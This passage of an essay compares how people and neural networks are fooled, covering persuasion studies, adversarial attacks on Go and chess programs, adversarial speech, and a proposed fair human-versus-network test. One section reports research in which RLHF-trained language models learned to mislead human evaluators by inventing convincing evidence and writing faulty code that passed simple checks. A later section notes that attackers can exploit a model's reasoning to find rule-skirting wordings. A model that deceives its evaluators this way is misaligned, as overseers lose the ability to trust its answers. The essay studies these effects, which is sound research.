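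It is also unclear how many of these people were fooled. A network that labels a panda a gibbon is wrong, but many political questions have no agreed answer, and someone who learns relevant facts may be right to change their mind. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The rest are more worrying, because people seemed unable to spot them. In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

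False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. This looks like a network relying on a non-robust feature. A long list of supporting facts usually indicates a strong case, but a persuader can also produce one for a weak case. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation but can't confirm it. More claims might also work because each adds a little support, or because one of them is more likely to appeal to the listener.

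### When approval replaces correctness

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether people are being misled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used such questions to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models to give answers that people approve of. People are too slow to judge every answer during training, so an automatic score usually replaces their judgment. This score is a surrogate too, although no one is attempting an attack.

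One model answered two-choice questions about passages of several thousand words and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it in two ways, with scores based either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on their general preferences between chatbot replies. Another model wrote short programs, and its score depended on whether they passed two simple tests, because people tended to check programs with simple tests of their own.

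Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the models' work. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program.

| Training | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after | People's overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
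| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. In the first row, people ended up being wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every case, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

The trained models misled people in ways that are easy to understand. They invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, kept their arguments consistent and made subtler reasoning mistakes. The programs they wrote became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

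The models were small even for 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The evaluators also had time limits, while the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who could take as long as they liked. Since people could find the right answer with enough time, the evaluators' errors seem to have been mostly failures of performance rather than ability.

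### Losing at Go and at chess

Games make comparison easier because people and programs play by the same rules and someone wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. They trained an adversary by playing it against KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't use its parameters.

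The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, yet the adversary lost to amateurs. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

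People can follow this plan, unlike the speckle that makes a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Volunteers have tuned the chess program Leela Chess Zero to beat people even when it starts without a knight, a rook or a queen. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a discussion among people working on the project, that they have Leela's network play hundreds of thousands of games with a piece missing, against networks that imitate human players.

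Changing how Leela looks ahead improved its play further. An ordinary chess program assumes that its opponent will find good replies, and a player who is a queen down usually loses against good replies. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a search that stops improving its prediction of the opponent's replies after a while but continues to improve its own moves, so it keeps planning for the mistakes of a weaker player. This raised Leela's rating against people online by about 150 points.

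In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's second-ranked player, lost 14–2 to Leela in fast games even though Leela started without a knight, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025). People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook against strong club players and masters. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In fast games with the same handicap, it had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 against some of the world's top 50 players. The report estimates that playing slowly was worth about 600 rating points to people.

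Leela's case differs somewhat from the Go adversary's, because Leela is a far stronger chess player than any person even without these changes. The Go adversary is a bad player that beats a superb one. The equivalent against humans would be a chess player who regularly beats grandmasters with a trick but loses to ordinary club players.

People and KataGo also differ in how they learn from losing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a losing score on his first day but won 20 to 14 overall. He said that earlier practice against a version without a queen had helped. A player in Kaufman's discussion won only about a fifth of some 1,400 games but became much better at avoiding Leela's stalemate tricks.

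Even the best players don't always learn quickly. Nakamura lost ten games in a row during his match, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. Several other grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but only Xiong came out ahead.

KataGo doesn't learn during a match, so its developers had to retrain it, adding positions from the attack to its training data. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that version at a higher setting, still by capturing a ring.

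Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the weakness. In each of nine rounds, they trained an adversary to find new attacks and trained KataGo to resist them. A new adversary then beat the resulting version of KataGo in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as that version's training. They also built a Go program with a different kind of network, and it was vulnerable to the same attack.

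The new attacks mostly changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these differences trivial, and players can easily explain to a novice how to defend against all the attacks. KataGo seems to learn about particular rings without learning what they have in common. This is evidence that its concept is alien, because a system that accepts a correction in one case but can't apply it to similar ones fails the most telling of the four tests. The original defeat is weaker evidence, since anyone can lose to a trick they have never seen.

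### False beliefs and faulty concepts

Most of the people in these experiments had, at worst, a false belief. If f\* is the correct way to apply a concept, and a deceiver makes a situation x look like a different situation x′, the person answers

f\*(x′) instead of f\*(x).

Someone who sees forged accounts may call a bankrupt company solvent. They know what "solvent" means, and they will change their answer once they learn the accounts are forged. The investors in the trust game likewise probably knew what a trustworthy partner is but had misleading evidence about their own partner.

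The altered panda is different because the attack leaves nearly all the evidence in place. A defender of the human-error reply could still argue that an early stage of the network distorts the picture, but we can't tell from a classifier's single answer which stage failed.

Some of the human errors here didn't depend on false information. In the attention game, the timing of the shapes caused the extra errors. In the game with two squares, people understood the rewards but not the pattern that steered their choices. These two cases most resemble attacks on networks, because people didn't have to understand the pattern for it to work. The effects were fairly small and took many trials to produce.

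Persuasion usually works through things people understand, such as reasons and evidence. It takes minutes or longer, and a persuader can rarely be sure how any one person will respond. An attacker can choose a wrong label in advance and make a standard image network produce it in a single pass, using a pattern that means nothing to people. So the manipulation of people supports the weak version of the reply much better than the strong one.

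A defender's best answer is that nobody has had anything like the access to people that attackers have to networks. Dezfouli and colleagues considered surrogates for a human player with at most ten units. The closest the 2025 persuasion experiments came to optimisation was using a model to predict which of 12 or 20 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for models with freely available parameters and about 0.6 for commercial ones. KataGo's attackers, by comparison, could test it as often as they liked and used the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor.

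The history of KataGo suggests that swindlers' failure to find a trick that works on nearly everyone, despite centuries of practice and strong motives, is weaker evidence that no such trick exists. Enthusiasts and professionals used the program from 2019 onwards, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before an automated search found it in 2022. After that, people could do it by hand.

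## What would a fair comparison of people and networks require?

People may seem harder to fool than networks partly because nobody can search a person for weaknesses as thoroughly as researchers searched KataGo. This unequal effort can make such comparisons unfair, and so can other factors.

### Firestone's three conditions

Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if neither side fails merely because something superficial hides its competence. He suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer in this sense.

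Researchers can give machines human limits. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, added a rough imitation of the eye to their networks. Researchers could also limit programs that play video games. Such a program may see the whole map at once and react faster than any person could, which might explain some strategies that human experts find nonsensical.

Researchers can also test people under the same limits as machines, as Zhou and Firestone did when they made people choose from a network's list of labels. The comparison also depends on how many answers each is allowed. Many networks label a particular picture of a teapot "golf ball". People say "teapot", but "golf ball" might be their next choice. Programmers often count a network as correct if the right label is among its top few, but usually accept only one answer from a person.

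People and networks sometimes need different materials for a test to measure the same thing in both. Psychologists who study rewards give children stickers, adults money and rats water, because money doesn't motivate rats. The experiment with cropped photographs is an example from machine vision. The network's accuracy dropped as sharply as people's only when the crops were based on the network's own failures.

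A difference that remains after such adjustments is probably deep. People need about six examples to learn one of Kim and colleagues' problems, which asks whether two shapes are the same, but the best network was still near chance after a million. Even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. Poor eyesight can't explain why people did better than the network, and both chose between the same two answers.

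### Comparing networks with idealised people

A comparison can also be unfair because the critic overestimates people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias anthropofabulation, which means judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. For example, researchers have compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers through plexiglass. They overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance didn't depend on such help.

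The same bias can affect how we count experience. In ten minutes of play with a toy, a child sees it from many angles, and the child's brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner estimates that this could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. Critics count it as one when they say that a child learns to recognise a toy from a single example, whereas a network needs thousands.

Buckner applies the charge to adversarial examples, starting with the meaningless patterns that networks label as familiar objects. Young children and adult chimpanzees struggle to distinguish what something looks like from what it is, and nobody trained the networks to make that distinction. Buckner adds in an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, that critics are comparing a network's quick, intuitive judgement with a person's considered one.

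The charge that critics compare networks with an ideal viewer is weaker for the altered picture of a panda, because experimenters have shown ordinary people pictures with equally small alterations, and those people made relatively few errors. Buckner also questions whether a network is wrong to use patterns that people can't see, since these may help it predict things that people can't, such as how proteins fold. That is a good reason not to dismiss the patterns, but the network is still wrong to call the picture a gibbon, because it shows a panda.

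Human baselines are often poor because of how researchers collect and report them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) mentions a claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images, when the study behind it had tested only one person. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models and found shortcomings in both collection and reporting.

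### How the question changes the answer

Even a large, careful study can underestimate people if it asks them the wrong question. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, showed this with adversarial speech, which is recordings that a speech-recognition program understands but that sound like noise to people. An earlier team had made such recordings by removing the features of speech that the program didn't use. That team asked people to write down what they heard and reported that 0% understood the messages.

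Writing down a whole message is a hard test, because a listener who catches a word or a rhythm may still have nothing definite to write. Lepori and Firestone made new recordings by the same method and asked people to choose between two options instead. They ran five experiments with 100 people each and published their plans in advance. On average, 77% of participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality.

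| What people had to decide | Correct (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Which of two clips was speech, when one was the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Whether a single clip was speech | 62.2% |
| Which word came next in a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options hidden until the clip had finished | 67.8% |
| The answer to a simple sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The sums are the most convincing, because mishearing one word usually changes the answer. Someone who caught only the word "minus" could still guess that the smaller of two options was right, so Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the sums where that guess would be wrong. People got 67.8% of those right.

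People still missed most of what the program recognised. If they guessed whenever they did not understand a sum, a score of 64.6% means that they understood about 29% of the sums. The next-word tasks also used only the 20 phrases that people had found easiest to recognise as speech. The recordings are adversarial only in the broad sense, because they sound nothing like the original speech. The result shows that the "0%" figure was badly wrong, but not that people hear in the recordings what the program recognises.

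Much of the evidence for the human-error reply comes from similarly fine-grained tests, such as asking which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat. Such tests are fair only if the network takes them too. The network did so in the cat-or-truck experiment, and it gave the answer the attacker intended far more often than people did. Comparing people's choice between two pictures with a network's choice among 1,000 labels could make people and networks look more alike than they are.

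A finer test can also reveal a difference between people and networks. Suppose a network labels a pattern "baseball", but people who can choose from several labels consistently prefer "chainlink fence". Lepori and Firestone point out that this preference is better evidence of a difference than people's failure to think of "baseball" on their own.

### Making the attacks equal

The most obvious inequality is that an attacker can compute gradients on a network but not on a brain. The simplest remedy is to hide the network's parameters, so that people and networks both face only transfer attacks, which are designed on a surrogate network and then tried on the target. But the surrogate will probably resemble another network more than it resembles a person. Researchers could correct for this by fitting one surrogate to people's answers and another to the target network's answers, then checking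 how well each predicts its target. If the network's surrogate predicts better, they can refit it to fewer answers until the two are equally accurate.

Attackers also put much more effort into fooling networks than into fooling people. They can try millions of inputs on a network, whereas a typical experiment gets at most a few hundred answers from each person. But when Guo and colleagues tested whether people could detect small changes to pictures, 50 people gave about 138,000 answers, with a median of 1,638 each. With that many answers, researchers could improve an attack on people over several rounds, much as they did with attacks on monkeys' neurons. They should then limit the attacker to the same number of answers from the network.

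The size of the change is harder to equalise. A pixel norm can give a faint speckle and a redrawn outline the same length, even if people find one much easier to see. A fairer unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. In practice, researchers can look for the length J at which people tell the altered picture from the original 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The size of a change d in these units is then

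m = ‖d‖ / J,

with J measured separately for each kind of change.

Suppose people first notice a certain kind of change when its length reaches 4, and name a different animal only when it reaches 24. If one unit is the smallest change people notice, fooling them takes six units. Fooling a network that gives a wrong label at a length of 1 takes a quarter of a unit. An attack is invisible to people if it is smaller than one unit. But people may resist such a small change only because their eyes didn't register it, which isn't evidence about their concepts. A fair test therefore also needs changes of two or more units.

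*Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) proposes a machine equivalent of the human just noticeable difference. Its method gradually distorts a picture and stops at the first version that the network mislabels. This is not an exact match, because people notice many changes that don't alter what they call the object. A closer match would add random noise inside the network and find the smallest change to the picture whose effect stands out from that noise.

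### Eyes, answers and attention

An ordinary classifier processes a picture once, but a person who looks for two seconds moves their eyes several times. Researchers can therefore test people at several viewing times, including unlimited time. A person's eyes and nerves also add noise, whereas a network gets the same numbers every time it processes the same picture. Researchers can add noise to the network's input, provided the attacker can take that noise into account. Firestone cites studies in which networks became somewhat more robust when researchers gave them a sharp centre of vision like the eye's, or a first stage modelled on the brain's visual areas.

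People and networks should choose from the same answers, including "none of these". People understand that option immediately, but a network has to learn it from examples, such as meaningless patterns and pictures of things that fit none of the other answers.

People also get bored and press the wrong button, which a network never does. Someone who guesses at random among nine options on 5% of trials will make errors on about 4.4% of all trials for reasons unrelated to the attack. Cowley and colleagues recommend easy trials that reveal who isn't paying attention, a random order of trials, a small pilot study, and questions about participants' screens. An attack should count as successful only if it produces more errors than a comparable control.

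### Can levelling go too far?

Restricting people to make them more like machines may remove the difference that the argument is about. A proofreader who gets one second per page will miss about as many mistakes as someone who can't spell, so although the test is equally hard for both, we can't tell from their scores which of them can spell.

The people in the 2018 experiment saw each picture for only about 70 milliseconds, but the divergence inference is about viewers in ordinary conditions. If people make mistakes when they have almost no time, their fast vision may share a weakness with networks. But the alteration still doesn't change their answer when they have time to look properly.

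We could remove only the obstacles that stop someone from showing what they know, and keep the abilities they use to recognise things. A poor screen and a short list of labels are clearly obstacles. A second look is harder to classify. If it only sharpens a blurred image, it removes an obstacle. If the viewer uses it to check the picture against what they know about pandas, it is part of applying the concept, and a test that rules it out doesn't test the whole concept. The experiments so far don't settle which description is more accurate.

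### Giving networks more instead

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving networks some of people's advantages without restricting people. For example, they can show the network several versions of a picture, such as different crops, and combine its answers. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports a method like this that was right on 58.6% of ordinary pictures and 40.3% of attacked ones, averaged over eight collections of pictures. Using 16 versions instead of 64 took less than a fifth of the time and hardly affected accuracy. The method compared well with training networks to resist attacks, but the network still lost nearly a third of its accuracy under attack.

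Another way is to give a model more time to reason. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in writing before they answer. More reasoning generally made attacks less successful, and in many text tasks the success rate fell almost to zero. The models had no special training against these attacks. Reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules, perhaps because attackers could find a wording that was arguably allowed.

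*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models. But the benefit reversed if an attacker could exploit the reasoning, because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reveal something it should have kept secret.

Attacks on pictures are more relevant here, and reasoning helps less against them. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. They tested three related models that answer questions about pictures, using 200 pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool several networks at once. Each model chose from 30 labels, with or without first writing out its reasoning.

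| Earlier training against attacks | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

With only 200 pictures, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 11 points could easily be chance. But the model without this training gained 12.5 points from reasoning on the unaltered pictures and 6.5 on the attacked ones, so the attack seems to have removed about half the benefit. Two much larger models without this training gained only 0.5 and 5 points on the attacked pictures.

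If a network loses evidence when it first processes an image, more reasoning may not recover it. McDonald and colleagues gave a model a long time to reason about an adversarially altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The model wrote that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer. After they made its image processing more robust, the same model mentioned the snout 28 times. A person who takes a second look gets new information from the picture, so giving a network several views probably imitates that better than giving it more time to reason.

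Longer reasoning can also do harm. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) finds that reasoning about pictures step by step makes models more accurate but also more sensitive to altered images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) suggests that long reasoning can draw a model's attention away from the picture and towards its own text. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models that had to ignore misleading text were less accurate when they reasoned for longer. That study compared longer and shorter answers to the same questions, so confusion may have caused the extra length rather than resulted from it. Newer models may also make better use of longer reasoning.

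### A test both sides could accept

Existing methods are good enough for a much fairer test than anyone has yet run. Defenders of the human-error reply and of the divergence inference could agree on the following plan before collecting any data:

1. Photographers take 600 new pictures of ten familiar kinds of animal, so that no network has trained on them. People with unlimited time must be able to name the animals at least 95% of the time. For each picture, a computer picks one of the nine wrong animals as the attacker's target.
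2. A separate group compares altered pictures with the originals to establish the just noticeable difference. The attacker's budgets are one, two and four of these units.
3. Attackers fit one surrogate to people and one to each network under test. Every surrogate starts as the same robust network, with a design unlike those of the networks being tested. Each learns from 50,000 of its target's answers to 400 of the photographs, collected over three rounds with improved attacks each time. For people, that means 1,000 answers from each of 50 viewers.
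4. The researchers check how well the surrogates predict answers to altered pictures they haven't learned from, and weaken the better ones until all are equally good.
5. The final test uses the other 200 photographs and new viewers, who choose among the ten animals and "none of these". Half can look for as long as they like, and half see each picture for 200 milliseconds. The networks are fresh copies trained from new random starting points, with the same 11 answers. Researchers test each one with a single view and with 16 slightly shifted and noisy views, and fit a separate surrogate to each version.

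The score at each budget m is

E(m) = share choosing the target after the attack − share choosing it after the mirrored alteration.

Random button presses add equally to both shares, so they cancel out. If 240 people each judge 50 altered pictures, they give 12,000 answers, or 1,000 for each combination of budget, viewing time and version of the alteration. That should be enough to detect an effect of about three percentage points.

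Attacks of one or two units would support the strong version of the human-error reply if they raised unhurried people's choice of the target by at least 20 points and the effect on networks was no more than twice as large. The results would support the divergence inference if networks shifted by more than 50 points at one unit, even with 16 views, while unhurried people shifted by less than three points at both one and two units. The crocodile conjecture suggests that people will hardly shift at one unit, since that limit is close to the point where they begin to notice a change.

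The largest budget is partly a check on the quality of the attack. If many people choose the target at four units but almost none do at two, a bad surrogate is less likely to explain the low figure. If people don't respond at four units either, the attack on them may have been poor, and the result shouldn't count as support for the divergence inference.

Some outcomes would support a narrower conclusion. If people shifted only when given 200 milliseconds, they would share a weakness with networks in fast vision but not in considered judgement. If 16 views brought a network's score down to the human level, its errors with one view would look more like failures of performance. If neither people nor networks shifted much at one unit, the familiar gap between them might be due largely to the access attackers normally have to networks.
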